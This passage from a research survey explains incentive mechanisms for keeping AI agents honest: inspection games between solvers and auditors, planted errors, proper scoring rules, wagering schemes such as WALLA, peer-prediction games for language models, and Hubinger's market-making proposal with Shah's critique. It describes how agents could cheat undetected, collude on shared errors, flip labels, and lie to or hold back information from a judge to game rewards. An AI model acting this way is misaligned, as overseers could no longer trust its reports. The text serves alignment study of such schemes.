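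Christiano also found that manipulators can break many currency systems by hoarding. They do so many favours that honest users run out of currency and stop trading. His solution is to value a payment by the proportional change it makes to a user's wealth, so that a user who is almost broke can still trade. If a judge issued a fixed number of points to a mixed group, malicious programs could hoard them in the same way and leave Alice unable to object.

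His thesis, *Manipulation-resistant online learning* (2017), extends the theory to other kinds of learning from users' feedback and shows how to limit the damage each malicious user can do. Many of them together could still do great damage, so he suggests charging an entry fee. This matters for AI programs because they are easy to copy.

### How often a self-interested auditor checks

Checking work takes resources, and a self-interested program will do it only if it benefits. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between a solver, which produces the work, and an auditor, which can send the work for a full examination. The idea comes from economic models of crime, where offenders weigh the potential gain against the chance and severity of punishment.

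In a slightly simplified version, a solver that cheats gains *g* if nobody audits it and loses *L* if someone does. Auditing costs *c*, and the auditor earns *r* if it finds cheating. Honest work and not auditing both earn zero. If the auditor checks with probability *q*, a cheating solver expects

(1 − *q*)*g* − *qL* = *g* − *q*(*g* + *L*).

The solver's expected gain from cheating is zero when the auditor checks with probability *q* = *g*/(*g* + *L*). If the solver cheats with probability *p*, the auditor expects *pr* − *c* from each check, which is zero when *p* = *c*/*r*. These two rates form an equilibrium.

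With *g* = 10, *L* = 90, *c* = 1 and *r* = 20, the auditor checks 10% of the work and the solver cheats 5% of the time. In 1,000 tasks, the solver cheats 50 times on average, and the auditor makes 100 checks and catches the solver cheating five times. The solver gains 450 points from the 45 times it isn't caught and loses 450 from the five times it is. The auditor spends 100 points on checking and earns 100 in rewards.

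Cheating can't fall to zero, because the auditor would then be paying for checks that found nothing. It would stop checking, and the solver would start cheating again. A harsher penalty doesn't help. If *L* rises from 90 to 190, the auditor checks only 5% of the work and the solver still cheats 5% of the time, so slightly more cheating goes undetected. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) credits Tsebelis, who applied such games to crime, with finding that penalties change how often the authorities enforce the law rather than how often people break it.

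In the version that Kolokoltsov and colleagues analyse, the inspector keeps the fine, so a larger fine does reduce cheating. This result supports Christiano's rule that a proposer must compensate a successful challenger. If the auditor received all 90 points of the penalty, the solver would cheat only 1.1% of the time.

Other changes make cheating more common. If an audit finds only half of all cheating, both rates double. If the auditor also loses 5 points each time it sends honest work for examination, the cheating rate rises from 5% to 24%, but the judge needs some penalty of this kind to discourage frivolous challenges.

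Adding auditors barely helps. Agarwal and colleagues warn that auditors may leave the checking to one another. If nine auditors split the reward whenever several find the same cheating, each checks about 1.2% of the work and the solver cheats 5.2% of the time. One helpful program would make much more difference. If Alice checked a random 11% of the work whether or not doing so earned her points, a self-interested solver would never cheat. She would spend 110 points per 1,000 tasks on this, which she could earn with four honest proposals.

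Agents in training may not settle at the equilibrium. When cheating is common, training makes the auditor check more. This reduces cheating, which makes checking less worthwhile, so the rates of cheating and checking can keep rising and falling. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training. They used Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small coding model, as both solver and auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined, and the auditor could write one test to expose a bug. A controller chose among eight sets of rewards according to how well each had worked recently.

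Wrong programs fell from 62% to 29% of the solver's responses, counting refusals, but stayed near 60% under fixed rewards. On 400 problems from another benchmark, the solver's rate was 57%, compared with 84% for a model trained on a simple fixed reward, but the solver also declined far more often and solved fewer problems. Agarwal and colleagues trained only once with each method, and they could run the code to see whether it worked. The result is promising for reducing ordinary mistakes, but it provides little evidence about a solver that hides flaws from the tests.

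### Planting errors

The judge can keep the auditor working by planting errors for it to find. Suppose the auditor still earns 20 points for each error and can't tell planted errors from real cheating. If 3% of tasks contain planted errors, cheating falls to about 2%, because planted errors and cheating together then reach the 5% that makes checking just worthwhile. If planted errors exceed 5%, the auditor will check everything even when the solver never cheats. This stops the cheating but requires ten times as many checks as before.

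The judge can use fewer points by sending the auditor a random 11% of the tasks and planting errors in 6% of those. The auditor expects to earn 1.2 points from each check and spends 1 point on it, so it checks every task it receives. The solver doesn't know which tasks the auditor will see, and it would lose a point on average by cheating. In 1,000 tasks, the judge awards about 130 points for the planted errors that the auditor finds. Previously, she awarded 100 points and let 45 cases of cheating through.

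*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) uses this idea in TrueBit, a system that lets blockchains outsource long computations. About once every thousand tasks, TrueBit makes the solver submit a wrong answer, and verifiers who report it receive a jackpot. The jackpot has to be at least a thousand times the cost of one check to cover the cost of checking every task.

Planted errors have to resemble the real ones, or the auditor will learn to look only for the planted kind. The employer in Christiano's proposal would struggle to invent errors as subtle as his staff's. TrueBit has the solver produce the error, but the solver could then tell a verifier where to look and share the jackpot. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes giving each task to several solvers instead, and splitting the reward evenly if their answers agree. Each solver has to submit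 an answer, so none can skip the check. But several copies of the same AI model may agree because they have all made the same mistake.

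## Paying for honest probabilities

Christiano's betting rule gives agents a reason to report odds slightly different from the ones they believe. A judge who wants honest odds can use a scoring rule instead. She asks each agent for a probability, waits for the outcome and pays according to a fixed formula. The formula is a *strictly proper scoring rule* if an agent expects a higher payment from reporting the probability it believes than from any other report.

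Some reasonable-looking payment formulas reward exaggeration. Suppose Alice thinks a program has a 70% chance of passing its tests, and the judge pays her points equal to the probability she gave to the actual result. If she reports 0.7, she expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points. If she claims to be certain the program will pass, she expects 0.7 points.

The quadratic rule, or Brier score, removes this temptation. Let *x* be 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. For a report of *p*, the judge pays 1 − (*x* − *p*)². If Alice believes the probability is *q*, she expects

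1 − *q*(1 − *p*)² − (1 − *q*)*p*² = 1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)².

Her report affects only the last term, which is zero if *p* = *q* and lowers her expected score otherwise. If her belief is 0.7, she expects 0.79 points for reporting it honestly and 0.70 for claiming certainty. The middle term gives her a reason to find out more. If she could run the tests in advance, she would expect a full point, a gain of 0.21 over reporting honestly without them.

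However, the judge also rewards agents that know nothing. An agent that reports 0.5 on every question collects 0.75 points each time, and ten copies of it collect ten times as much. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014) point out in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* that scoring rules need an outside subsidy, and that if nobody can lose, uninformed forecasters have an incentive to join under several names.

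### Making bad forecasters pay good ones

Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, remove the subsidy by having the agents pay one another. Each agent *i* reports a probability and wagers an amount *w*ᵢ. After the outcome, it has a score *s*ᵢ between 0 and 1. Its net payoff under their *weighted-score mechanism* is its wager times the difference between its score and the average score, where the average weights each agent by its wager:

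*w*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ − Σⱼ*w*ⱼ*s*ⱼ / *W*),

where *W* is the total of all the wagers. Suppose Alice wagers 10 points and reports 0.9, while Bob wagers 30 and reports 0.6.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Wager | 10 | 30 |
| Report | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Score if the program passes | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Payoff if it passes | +1.125 | −1.125 |
| Score if it fails | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Payoff if it fails | −3.375 | +3.375 |

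If the program passes, the weighted average score is (10 × 0.99 + 30 × 0.84)/40 = 0.8775. Alice beats it by 0.1125 and gains 10 times that, or 1.125. Bob falls short by 0.0375 and loses 30 times that, which is also 1.125.

The payoffs always sum to zero, because their first terms add up to Σ*w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ and their second terms subtract *W* times the average score, which is the same amount.

Alice's own score is part of the average. Collecting the terms that contain it gives her a payoff of *w*ᵢ(1 − *w*ᵢ/*W*)*s*ᵢ minus an amount that her report doesn't affect. In the example, her score is multiplied by 7.5. The multiplier is positive whenever somebody else has wagered, so she does best by maximizing her expected score, which means reporting what she believes. This is true whatever the others report or wager, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

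The incentive can be weak, though. If Alice reports 0.8 instead of 0.9, she loses only 7.5 × 0.01 = 0.075 points on average. She would accept that loss if she cared even slightly about influencing the judge.

The mechanism is also *sybilproof*, meaning that an agent gains nothing by splitting its wager among several identities. If Alice divides her 10 points among ten copies that all report 0.9, everyone's total stays the same. This is useful when the forecasters are programs that anyone can copy. In their later paper, Lambert and colleagues prove that the version with the quadratic score is essentially the only wagering mechanism that has this property, treats all agents alike, pays more for greater accuracy and depends only on each agent's share of the total wager.

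It does let a newcomer make a guaranteed profit when other agents disagree, a loophole that Chen, Devanur and colleagues describe in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*. Suppose Carol knows nothing about the program but knows what Alice and Bob have reported. Any report between 0.65 and 0.687 earns her a profit whether the program passes or fails. If she wagers 10 points on 0.675, the weighted average of their reports, she gains 0.135 points either way.

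Alice and Bob could use the same trick together. If a third agent has wagered 40 points and they both switch to reporting 0.675, their joint payoff rises by 0.34 whatever the outcome. The judge's weighted average doesn't change, but she no longer sees that they disagreed. Lambert and colleagues say that a group maximizes its total payoff only if every member reports honestly, which is true when the members share one belief but not when they disagree.

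### Three premises

The proof of honesty assumes that agents are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average winnings. Lambert and colleagues think this is reasonable when little money is at stake, and their mechanism keeps losses small. In the example, Alice can lose at most about a third of her wager.

The judge must also eventually observe an outcome. She could use her own later verdict, as in Christiano's bets, but the agents would then forecast her mistakes too.

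The third premise is that beliefs are *immutable*, meaning that an agent doesn't change its mind because of what others bet. Suppose Alice thinks the program has an even chance of passing and wagers 10 points. From experience, she expects the other agents to wager 30 points in total if it is going to pass and only 10 if it is going to fail. Her score is multiplied by 7.5 if the program passes and by 5 if it fails. She loses more points from a forecasting error if the program passes, so she does best to report a probability of 7.5/(7.5 + 5) = 0.6, although she believes it is 0.5.

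With a wager of 1 point, her best report would be about 0.516. Lambert and colleagues find the same pattern more generally. When agents start with the same beliefs and learn from one another's actions, the mechanism produces a slight bias, which vanishes as each agent's share of the total wager shrinks.

### Why rational agents might refuse to bet

A more basic difficulty arises when agents learn from one another. If agents start with the same beliefs, update them correctly on any evidence, and all know that they all do this, they should not bet against one another in a zero-sum market, even if each has private information. The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved this result, known as the *no-trade theorem*.

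Suppose Alice and Bob bet only when each expects to gain, after allowing for the fact that the other has agreed to bet. Judged by the beliefs they started with, Alice gains on average across all the situations in which they would bet, and so does Bob. But Alice's gains are Bob's losses, so their averages must add up to zero. Neither can expect to gain, so they have no reason to bet.

In the earlier example, Alice and Bob each expect to gain 0.675 points because each treats its own probability as final and doesn't count the other's as evidence. Their expectations cannot both be correct. Lambert and colleagues avoid the theorem's conclusion by assuming that their agents don't meet all its conditions. They note that real people bet in zero-sum markets because they start with different beliefs, overrate themselves or reason imperfectly.

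Language models would probably bet as well, given how often both sides of a debate expected to win in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment. But better models may not be so overconfident, so a judge can't count on this. Copies of one model that have read different documents already come close to meeting the theorem's conditions, since they start with the same beliefs and differ only in their information. The theorem applies only if one agent's gain is another's loss, so the judge can give such agents a reason to bet by adding some points of her own.

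### Larger stakes and unreliable outcomes

A disadvantage of small losses is that Alice and Bob would still like to make a side bet after using the weighted-score mechanism. Both expect to profit if one sells the other a ticket that costs 0.75 and pays 1 if the program passes. *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2018) describes an earlier result that no mechanism with non-random payoffs can use up all such profitable bets while also keeping agents honest, making participation worthwhile and costing the organizer nothing.

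They get around this with a lottery. Each agent receives tickets in proportion to the points the weighted-score mechanism would have given it, and the holder of the one winning ticket gets all the wagers. If the program passes, that mechanism would have given Alice 11.125 of the 40 points, so she has a 28% chance of winning all 40. If it fails, her chance is 17%. Her average payoff is the same as before, so a risk-neutral Alice still reports honestly.

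But when the program passes, she loses her entire wager 72% of the time even though her forecast was better than Bob's. This would be a bad tradeoff for a judge who gives agents limited budgets or uses their winnings to identify the reliable ones.

Their second method is more useful for a judge who makes mistakes. It randomly flips the outcome used to score each agent, then adjusts the scores so that the flips cancel out on average. The same adjustment works if the recorded outcome was already unreliable. Suppose the judge is wrong about one in ten working programs and one in ten broken ones. For a report of 0.9, she would award 1.09 points if she records a pass and 0.09 if she records a failure. If the program works, Alice receives 0.9 × 1.09 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.99 points on average, the same score an infallible judge would have given her.

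The judge has to know her own error rate, and her errors have to be random. If Bob can tell which broken programs will fool her, he'll earn more by forecasting her mistakes.

### Wagers that language models learn

In July 2026, Yuhong Luo, David Pennock and Xintong Wang proposed a version for language models, called WALLA, in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*. They wanted to combine several models' predictions and give more weight to whichever model knew most about each question. Wagers could supply these weights, but under the weighted-score mechanism, an agent that expects to beat the average should wager as much as it can, and any other agent should wager nothing. The judge therefore learns little from the size of a wager about how much better the agent expects to be.

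WALLA pays each agent

*w*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ − *cw*ᵢ).

The baseline *b*ᵢ comes only from the other agents' reports and wagers, and *c* sets the rate of a tax on large wagers. Suppose *c* is one half, as in the experiments, and Alice expects to beat the baseline by 0.2. A wager of 0.1 earns her 0.015 points on average, a wager of 0.2 earns her 0.02, and a wager of 0.4 earns her nothing. In general, her best wager is her expected advantage divided by 2*c*, or zero if she expects to do worse than the baseline.

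Leaving Alice out of her own baseline also removes the bias that arises when agents learn from one another. Only her own wager now multiplies her score, so others' total wager cannot make an error cost her more in one outcome than in the other. Honest reporting is a dominant strategy even if she updates her beliefs based on what others do.

*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* proves that reporting honestly and wagering in proportion to expected advantage is an equilibrium, both for copies of the same model that have different private information and for different models that hold different beliefs about the same question.

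Getting these properties means that the payments no longer balance. With the settings in the experiments, the organizer could lose up to half a point per question, however many agents took part.

One way to compute the baseline is to average the other agents' scores, but Carol can then still guarantee herself a profit if her wager is small enough. The other is to score the other agents' average prediction, in which case Carol's compromise report would earn her nothing before tax. With this second baseline, however, an agent can sometimes gain when a rival's forecast improves.

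Luo and colleagues kept the models fixed and gave each one a small neural network that chose a wager based on the model's internal state after a question. An agent can calculate from its payout how far it beat the baseline, and therefore what it should have wagered. The network learned from experience to predict that wager. No agent saw another's prediction or wager.

The four models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters each, and dated from 2024. Two specialized in medicine. Luo and colleagues compared WALLA with equal weights, weights based on each model's confidence, programs that route each question to a suitable model, and a central network that read every model's internal state. This table gives the percentage of correct answers on medical exam questions (MedMCQA), general exam questions (MMLU) and school science questions (ARC-Challenge).

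| Questions | Equal weights | Best single model | WALLA | Central network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 76.5 | 79.8 | 81.2 | 82.7 |
| MMLU | 85.2 | 87.2 | 86.8 | 87.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 87.4 | 90.4 | 89.9 | 90.4 |

On two of the three sets, a user would have done just as well by asking the best model alone. But the user would have had to know which model was best. Gemma 2 was best on MMLU and ARC-Challenge but only third best on the medical questions.

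The wagers helped more when one agent had information that the others lacked. In one test, eight copies of a medical model answered questions about biomedical research, and only one received the relevant abstract. The group was right 67% of the time with equal weights and 87% with WALLA, almost as often as a copy with the abstract would be alone.

A synthetic forecasting task tested whether the wagers measured more than confidence. The evidence often made the correct forecast less certain, so informed copies gave less confident forecasts than uninformed ones. With one informed copy out of four, weighting the forecasts by confidence did worse than weighting them equally. WALLA always gave the informed copy the largest wager, and the combined forecast was far more accurate. With twelve copies, the informed copy still had the largest wager, but the combined forecast was much worse, presumably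 because the other eleven copies' small wagers added up.

These wagers differed slightly from those in the theory. Suppose an agent beats the baseline by 0.4 on half of a set of similar questions and falls short by 0.4 on the rest. Its expected advantage is zero, so it should wager nothing. But in hindsight its best wager was 0.4 on half the questions and zero on the rest, so a network that predicts the average of these will wager 0.2 and lose 0.02 points per question to the tax.

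On MedMCQA, Gemma 2 and the medical model BioMistral both lost points on average, although either could have broken even by never wagering. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their training method encourages agents to keep participating.

The experiments also did not test honesty. The models' predictions came straight from their fixed weights, and rewards affected only their wagers, so no model could learn to misreport. The only evidence that WALLA makes self-interested agents honest is therefore the proof. The experiments do show that models can learn roughly when they are better informed than others.

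### When nobody learns the answer

All of these rules need an outcome, and for many questions the judge will never have one. *Peer prediction* instead compares agents' reports with one another. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employer who pays several people to label images but doesn't know the right labels. The workers might lie, or they might be lazy and label the images without looking.

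Paying reviewers for agreeing with each other can reward dishonesty. Suppose Alice and Bob both review a program. One program in ten is broken, and each reviewer independently reaches the right conclusion 80% of the time. Alice concludes that this one is broken. Since broken programs are rare, the chance that she is right is only 31%, and the chance that Bob will also call it broken is 38%. If the judge pays them for agreeing, Alice is more likely to be paid if she says that the program works.

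A proper scoring rule solves this if the judge treats Bob's report as the outcome. When Alice reports a fault, the judge enters on her behalf a 38% forecast that Bob will report one too. When Alice says the program works, the judge enters 22%, which is the correct figure for a reviewer who found no fault. The judge scores the forecast with the quadratic rule. If Bob is honest, Alice's honest report always selects the right forecast, and a false report lowers her score by (0.38 − 0.22)², or about 0.03 points, on average. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, even though nobody finds out whether the program works.

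Unfortunately, honest work isn't the only equilibrium. If Bob calls every program fine without reading it, Alice's best strategy is to do the same. With no effort, they then earn about 0.95 points each per program, compared with 0.81 for honest work. An equilibrium like this is *uninformative*, because the judge learns nothing about the programs from the reports.

The judge also has to know that one program in ten is broken and that reviewers are right 80% of the time. Han and colleagues criticize most peer-prediction mechanisms for assuming this kind of knowledge. Their mechanism instead estimates how the agents' reports relate to one another and lowers its payments as the estimates improve, while keeping honest reporting optimal with high probability. The total cost of starting without this knowledge grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so running a hundred times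 as many rounds cuts the average cost per round about tenfold. But they assume that each agent cares only about its payment in the current round. A more patient agent could misreport early to distort the judge's estimates.

### Models that grade one another

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies peer prediction to language models. One model answers questions, and several others, called discriminators, privately judge whether each answer is correct. Earlier work rewarded a generator and one discriminator for agreeing, which gave them a reason to settle on the same wrong answer. In a peer elicitation game, the payment instead depends on how two discriminators' judgements vary together over many answers, and calculating it requires no prior knowledge of their accuracy.

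Suppose Alice and Bob each label eight answers "correct" or "incorrect", and the judge splits the answers into two batches of four. For each batch, the judge computes the determinant of the two-by-two table of their reports. This is the number of answers both call correct times the number both call incorrect, minus the number only Alice calls correct times the number only Bob calls correct. In the first batch, they both say "correct" twice and "incorrect" twice, so the determinant is 4. In the second, they both say "correct" twice and "incorrect" once, and they disagree once, so it is 2. Alice and Bob each receive the product of the two determinants, which is 8 points.

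If they call everything correct, both determinants are zero and they earn nothing. If Alice guesses at random, she earns nothing on average. This makes the lazy equilibrium unattractive. But if Alice reverses all her judgements, both determinants change sign and their product is still 8, so she is paid the same. Han and colleagues note that no peer-prediction mechanism can rule out such relabelling unless the judge has prior knowledge. They also prove that reversed reports lose no information, so a judge who checked a few answers could detect the reversal and undo it.

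Chen and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy, which is true except for such ties. Their proof assumes that the questions are similar, that each agent uses the same strategy on all of them, and that the agents' judgements are independent given the correct answer. It also assumes that an agent has only its judgement of correctness to report, which is a serious restriction.

Suppose half the answers are correct and each agent judges 80% of them correctly, with independent errors. The determinant of the joint probability matrix of their reports is then 0.09. If both agents instead report whether the answer is longer than average, they always agree, and the determinant is 0.25. Since the payment multiplies two determinants, they would earn nearly eight times as much for reporting length as for reporting correctness.

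In the experiments, three discriminators, each with about seven billion parameters, adjusted their judgements over ten rounds of the game and then decided the answer by majority vote. The vote was right on 87.0% of ARC-Challenge questions and 70.7% of MMLU questions, compared with 78.0% and 60.0% for the best of four other methods. Part of this gain comes from a weak comparison, because those methods also used a majority vote and two of the three models were poor. The best discriminator alone scored 82.9% and 62.7% before the game.

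On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the vote was only 22.5% accurate, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Chen and colleagues also prove that the agents' strategies converge to honesty, but the proof relies on keeping those strategies close to an honest starting point. The game improved the judgements of models that were already trying to answer correctly, but the experiments did not test whether the payments would make a dishonest model honest.

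### Agents that make the same mistakes

The discriminators in this experiment were related. One was the same Qwen model that wrote the answers. Another was a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further on the output of its own R1 model, and the third also came from DeepSeek. Chen and colleagues argue that the models' judgements are naturally independent because each model runs separately. Running them separately prevents them from copying one another's answers, but they can still share errors that they learned from the same data.

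Shared errors make the majority less reliable and the payments larger. If three agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they make exactly the same errors, the majority is right only 80% of the time, but the judge pays them more because their constant agreement raises the determinant from 0.09 to 0.25.

An agent has a reason to lie when it can predict its peers' mistakes, not merely when it shares them. If Alice knows only her own judgement of each answer, reporting it honestly is the best way to match Bob's reports, even if they often make the same mistakes. But suppose she recognizes an answer as a popular misconception and expects Bob, who learned from the same websites, to accept it. She'll usually earn more by calling it correct. This incentive to repeat errors grows as agents understand their peers better.

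A judge could choose agents with different training data, but most large models learn from much of the same internet. She could also take the time to answer a random sample of the questions herself and score the agents using her answers as the outcomes. If the agents can't tell which questions she will check, and the reward on those questions is large enough, Alice does better by reporting the misconception.

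## Predicting where the judge's opinion will settle

A judge who scores agents against her own answers can hear arguments before answering, so an agent has to forecast the opinion she ends up with. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes training one model to make this forecast and another to find arguments that change it. After training, the judge discards the second model and asks the first her questions. If the training works, she gets the opinion she would hold after hearing every relevant argument, without having to hear any.

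### The procedure

Suppose the question is whether a program will work in production. Training on this question has four steps:

1. The *predictor* estimates how likely the judge will finally think it is that the program works.
2. The *adversary* sees this estimate and writes an argument to move it as far as possible, up or down.
3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new estimate. The two models keep going until the estimate stops moving.
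4. The judge reads all the arguments and gives her own probability.

Let *p*ₜ be the predictor's estimate in round *t*, and let *p*\* be the judge's final probability. The adversary's reward for an argument is the distance that the estimate moves:

|*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ|.

The predictor's penalty in each round is

−*p*\* log *p*ₜ − (1 − *p*\*) log(1 − *p*ₜ).

This is a logarithmic scoring rule with the judge's final opinion in place of an observed outcome. The penalty is smallest when *p*ₜ equals *p*\*. In this invented example, the judge ends up at 0.8.

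| Predictor's estimate | Adversary's next argument | Adversary's reward | Predictor's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | The program failed a test | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | The test used the wrong version of a library | 0.5 | 1.03 |
| 0.8 | Nothing it can say moves the estimate | 0 | 0.50 |

If the predictor had output 0.8 throughout, its penalty would have been 0.50 in every round. Training therefore leads it to account for both the failed test and the explanation in advance, and the adversary then gains nothing by mentioning either. At the fixed point that Hubinger wants, the predictor outputs the judge's final opinion immediately and no argument changes its estimate.

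The name comes from an analogy with a prediction market. Suppose a share that pays $1 if the program works costs 50 cents, and a trader with $100 can raise the program's chance of working to 80%. He buys 200 shares before he acts, and afterward they are worth $160 on average. If he can lower the chance to 20% instead, he can make the same profit by betting on failure. A stable price therefore suggests that nobody can profit by changing the chance any further. In Hubinger's scheme, the traders bet on the judge's opinion and use arguments to change it.

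The same method works for questions with many possible answers. The predictor assigns a probability to each answer the judge might write, and the adversary's reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the old forecast predicts the new one.

### Bets on facts and bets between debaters

In a bet on facts, an agent that knows the program is broken can bet on failure and wait, because no argument will make the program work. But when the bet is on the judge's opinion, a falsehood that convinces the judge changes the outcome.

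In a bet between two debaters, each defends a side, but the adversary gains by moving the estimate in either direction. This helps when both experts want Judy to overestimate the number of trees, because an adversary could profit by lowering her estimate. Hubinger similarly argues that debate shows the judge only the best arguments for the two most convincing answers, whereas an adversary can argue for any answer. He thought this probably made market making's fixed point better than debate's, but he did not believe it very strongly.

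The game is also not zero-sum. When the adversary explained the failed test, it earned 0.5 and the predictor's estimate improved.

### Stable but wrong

An opinion can stop changing without being correct. One commenter on Hubinger's post imagined an adversary whose first message persuades the judge to give a wrong answer and read nothing else. Another pointed out that a judge who had run out of the room would also have a stable opinion. Hubinger accepted that some false arguments might be more convincing than any true ones, even to people who had heard every reply.

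His partial remedy is cross-examination. Suppose the adversary invented the failed test. In the next round, the adversary can question a saved copy of the model that wrote the argument, find a contradiction and show it to the judge. The estimate returns from 0.3 to 0.9, which earns the adversary 0.6. Over time, the predictor learns that such lies get exposed and stops changing its estimate in response, so the adversary no longer gains by telling them. However, this deters only lies that the adversary can expose in a way the judge understands.

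Some opinions also take far too long to settle. A commenter asked what would happen with a question as hard for the judge as the merits of liberal democracy would have been for an educated person in 1690. If the debate always stops after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor learns to forecast the judge's opinion at that point, which may depend mostly on what she believed beforehand. Hubinger preferred to continue until the estimate converges, but he could not say how a trained predictor would handle a question that takes longer than any it had seen. He guessed that if developers just scaled up the methods of the time, the model would try to trick them.

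### Adding up a long list

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued in a comment on Hubinger's post that market making was less powerful than debate. In market making, the judge has to reach the right answer from a limited number of arguments by a source she has no reason to trust, so she can learn only what a short argument can show her directly. In a debate, she only has to decide which of two arguments is better. The debaters can skip everything they agree on and follow a single line of disagreement through an enormous tree of claims.

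Shah's example is the sum of *N* numbers, where each argument may add only two numbers. For a list of 1,024 numbers, debaters need about ten steps, because they can keep halving the list until their disagreement is about a single number, as Alice and Bob did with the trees. The adversary in market making can't do this, because the judge has no reason to believe what it says about either half, so the adversary would have to take her through all 1,023 additions.

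Hubinger replied that the arguments could cite the predictor's own answers. The judge would then listen to only two kinds of argument:

- The sum of a list containing one number is that number.
- The sum of a longer list is *z*, because the predictor gives *x* for the first half and *y* for the second half, and *x* + *y* = *z*.

He shows by induction that a predictor that no argument can move must give the right total. If it gave the wrong answer for a list of one number, the adversary could correct it with the first kind of argument, so it must get all of these lists right. Suppose it also gets every list shorter than *n* right. Both halves of a list of *n* numbers are shorter than *n*, so *x* and *y* are correct, and the judge can check that they add up to *z*. The adversary can therefore argue only for the correct total. If the predictor gave any other total, the adversary could move it,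 so it must also get lists of *n* numbers right.

For the list 3, 5, 2, 7, the predictor must give 8 as the sum of the first half and 9 as the sum of the second. If it gives 18 for the whole list, the adversary cites the 8 and the 9, the judge adds them, and the estimate moves to 17. The judge never has to check more than one addition, however long the list is.

Hubinger thought the argument would extend to any problem a computer can solve. In *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), he adapted one of his proofs about market making to amplification, a scheme in which a model learns to imitate a person who can consult the model. This kind of power is therefore not unique to markets.

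### Answers that support each other

Shah objected that the judge now has to trust the predictor on questions she can't check. Early in training, many of its answers are wrong. If the adversary cites one of them and the judge accepts it, her verdict trains the predictor to make another mistake.

Lists are safe because each half is shorter than the whole, so every chain of arguments ends with a single number. Other arguments can be circular. Suppose the predictor says that 2 + 5 = 8 and that 8 − 5 = 2. The adversary can defend each wrong answer by citing the other, using valid algebra both times. Shah asks the reader to imagine much longer equations, where the judge can follow the algebra but can't calculate the result. A pair of wrong answers could then be stable too.

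He acknowledged that this might not matter in practice, because there are usually many ways to argue for the truth, and the predictor would have to be wrong in a matching way on all of them. For instance, the adversary could also work out 2 + 5 by adding one to 2 + 4.

Hubinger agreed that the judge has to break problems into smaller ones, and noted that amplification has the same difficulty. If the judge doesn't do this, there can be several fixed points, and whatever selects one of them could have a lot of power over the answer. He thought the judge could in theory always find smaller problems if the question was computable. Shah replied that the judge would not manage this in practice.

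Another commenter suggested that the judge would prefer arguments from simpler cases. If the predictor gives 143 as the sum of all but the last number, and the last number is 12, then 155 is a more convincing total than one reached by a roundabout subtraction. Correct answers would then spread from short lists to long ones during training. But the commenter conceded that this is less natural outside computation, where it may not be obvious which case is simpler. Shah agreed that simple algorithmic problems were probably fine.

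Small errors can also build up, as another commenter pointed out. The total for 1,024 numbers depends on the answers for 2,046 shorter lists. If the predictor gets each of these right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that they are all right is about 13%. A correct total may then not match what the arguments support, so training may not reward it.

Shah conceded the main theoretical point. If arguments can cite the predictor, the judge trusts the citations and the training doesn't break, then market making can solve any computable problem in the limit. But he doubted that the training would reach that limit.

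### Counting coins

Shah illustrated this doubt with a pile of flipped coins. Both models can see every coin, but the judge can look at only one at a time. She estimates how many are heads by counting the heads she has seen and assuming that half of the other coins are heads.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 coins are heads, and the adversary shows the judge one random coin in each of ten rounds. On average she sees six heads and counts half of the remaining 990 coins as heads, so her final estimate is 501. The predictor can see that the answer is 600, but it has to forecast the judge's opinion, so it predicts 501. Each head shown then raises its prediction by about 0.4, and each tail lowers it by about 0.6. If the adversary's reward is the size of the change in the predicted number of heads, it earns about 0.48 per round on average.

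If the predictor always said 600, the adversary would earn nothing. The adversary therefore does better if its choices are hard to predict. Shah was less sure what would happen when there are few enough coins to show all of them, but he suspected the adversary would learn to hold back some coins at random. The judge could avoid the problem with a cleverer strategy, but Shah thought it unreasonable to expect her to discover one for every question.

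The same incentive could lead the adversary to lie. In another of Shah's examples, the adversary claims to have picked two of 100 numbers at random and found 20 and 30, which suggests a total of 2,500. In fact it chose two of the largest numbers, and the total is about 1,000. Even if the judge corrects this later, the adversary has already gained from the movement. Hubinger answered that if another argument always undoes the deception, the predictor will eventually learn to ignore the deception, and the adversary will have no reason to attempt it.

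### Rewarding one step at a time

Hubinger replied that the adversary in the coin example is not *myopic*. A myopic model cares only about its reward for the current step. He wants both models to be myopic, for two reasons.

One purpose of making the adversary myopic is to stop it from releasing information slowly. Katja Grace had earlier suggested paying a liar whenever their information changes your mind. According to Hubinger, Christiano eventually rejected her scheme because a liar who plans ahead would divide the information into tiny pieces. Suppose a buyer wants to know how many of 100 coins are heads, and pays one point for each unit that his estimate moves. If the informant reveals all the coins together, the estimate moves from 50 by about four on average, so she earns about four points. If she reveals them one at a time, each coin moves the estimate by half a unit, and she earns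 50 points in total. A myopic informant ignores later payments, so she has no reason to hold information back.

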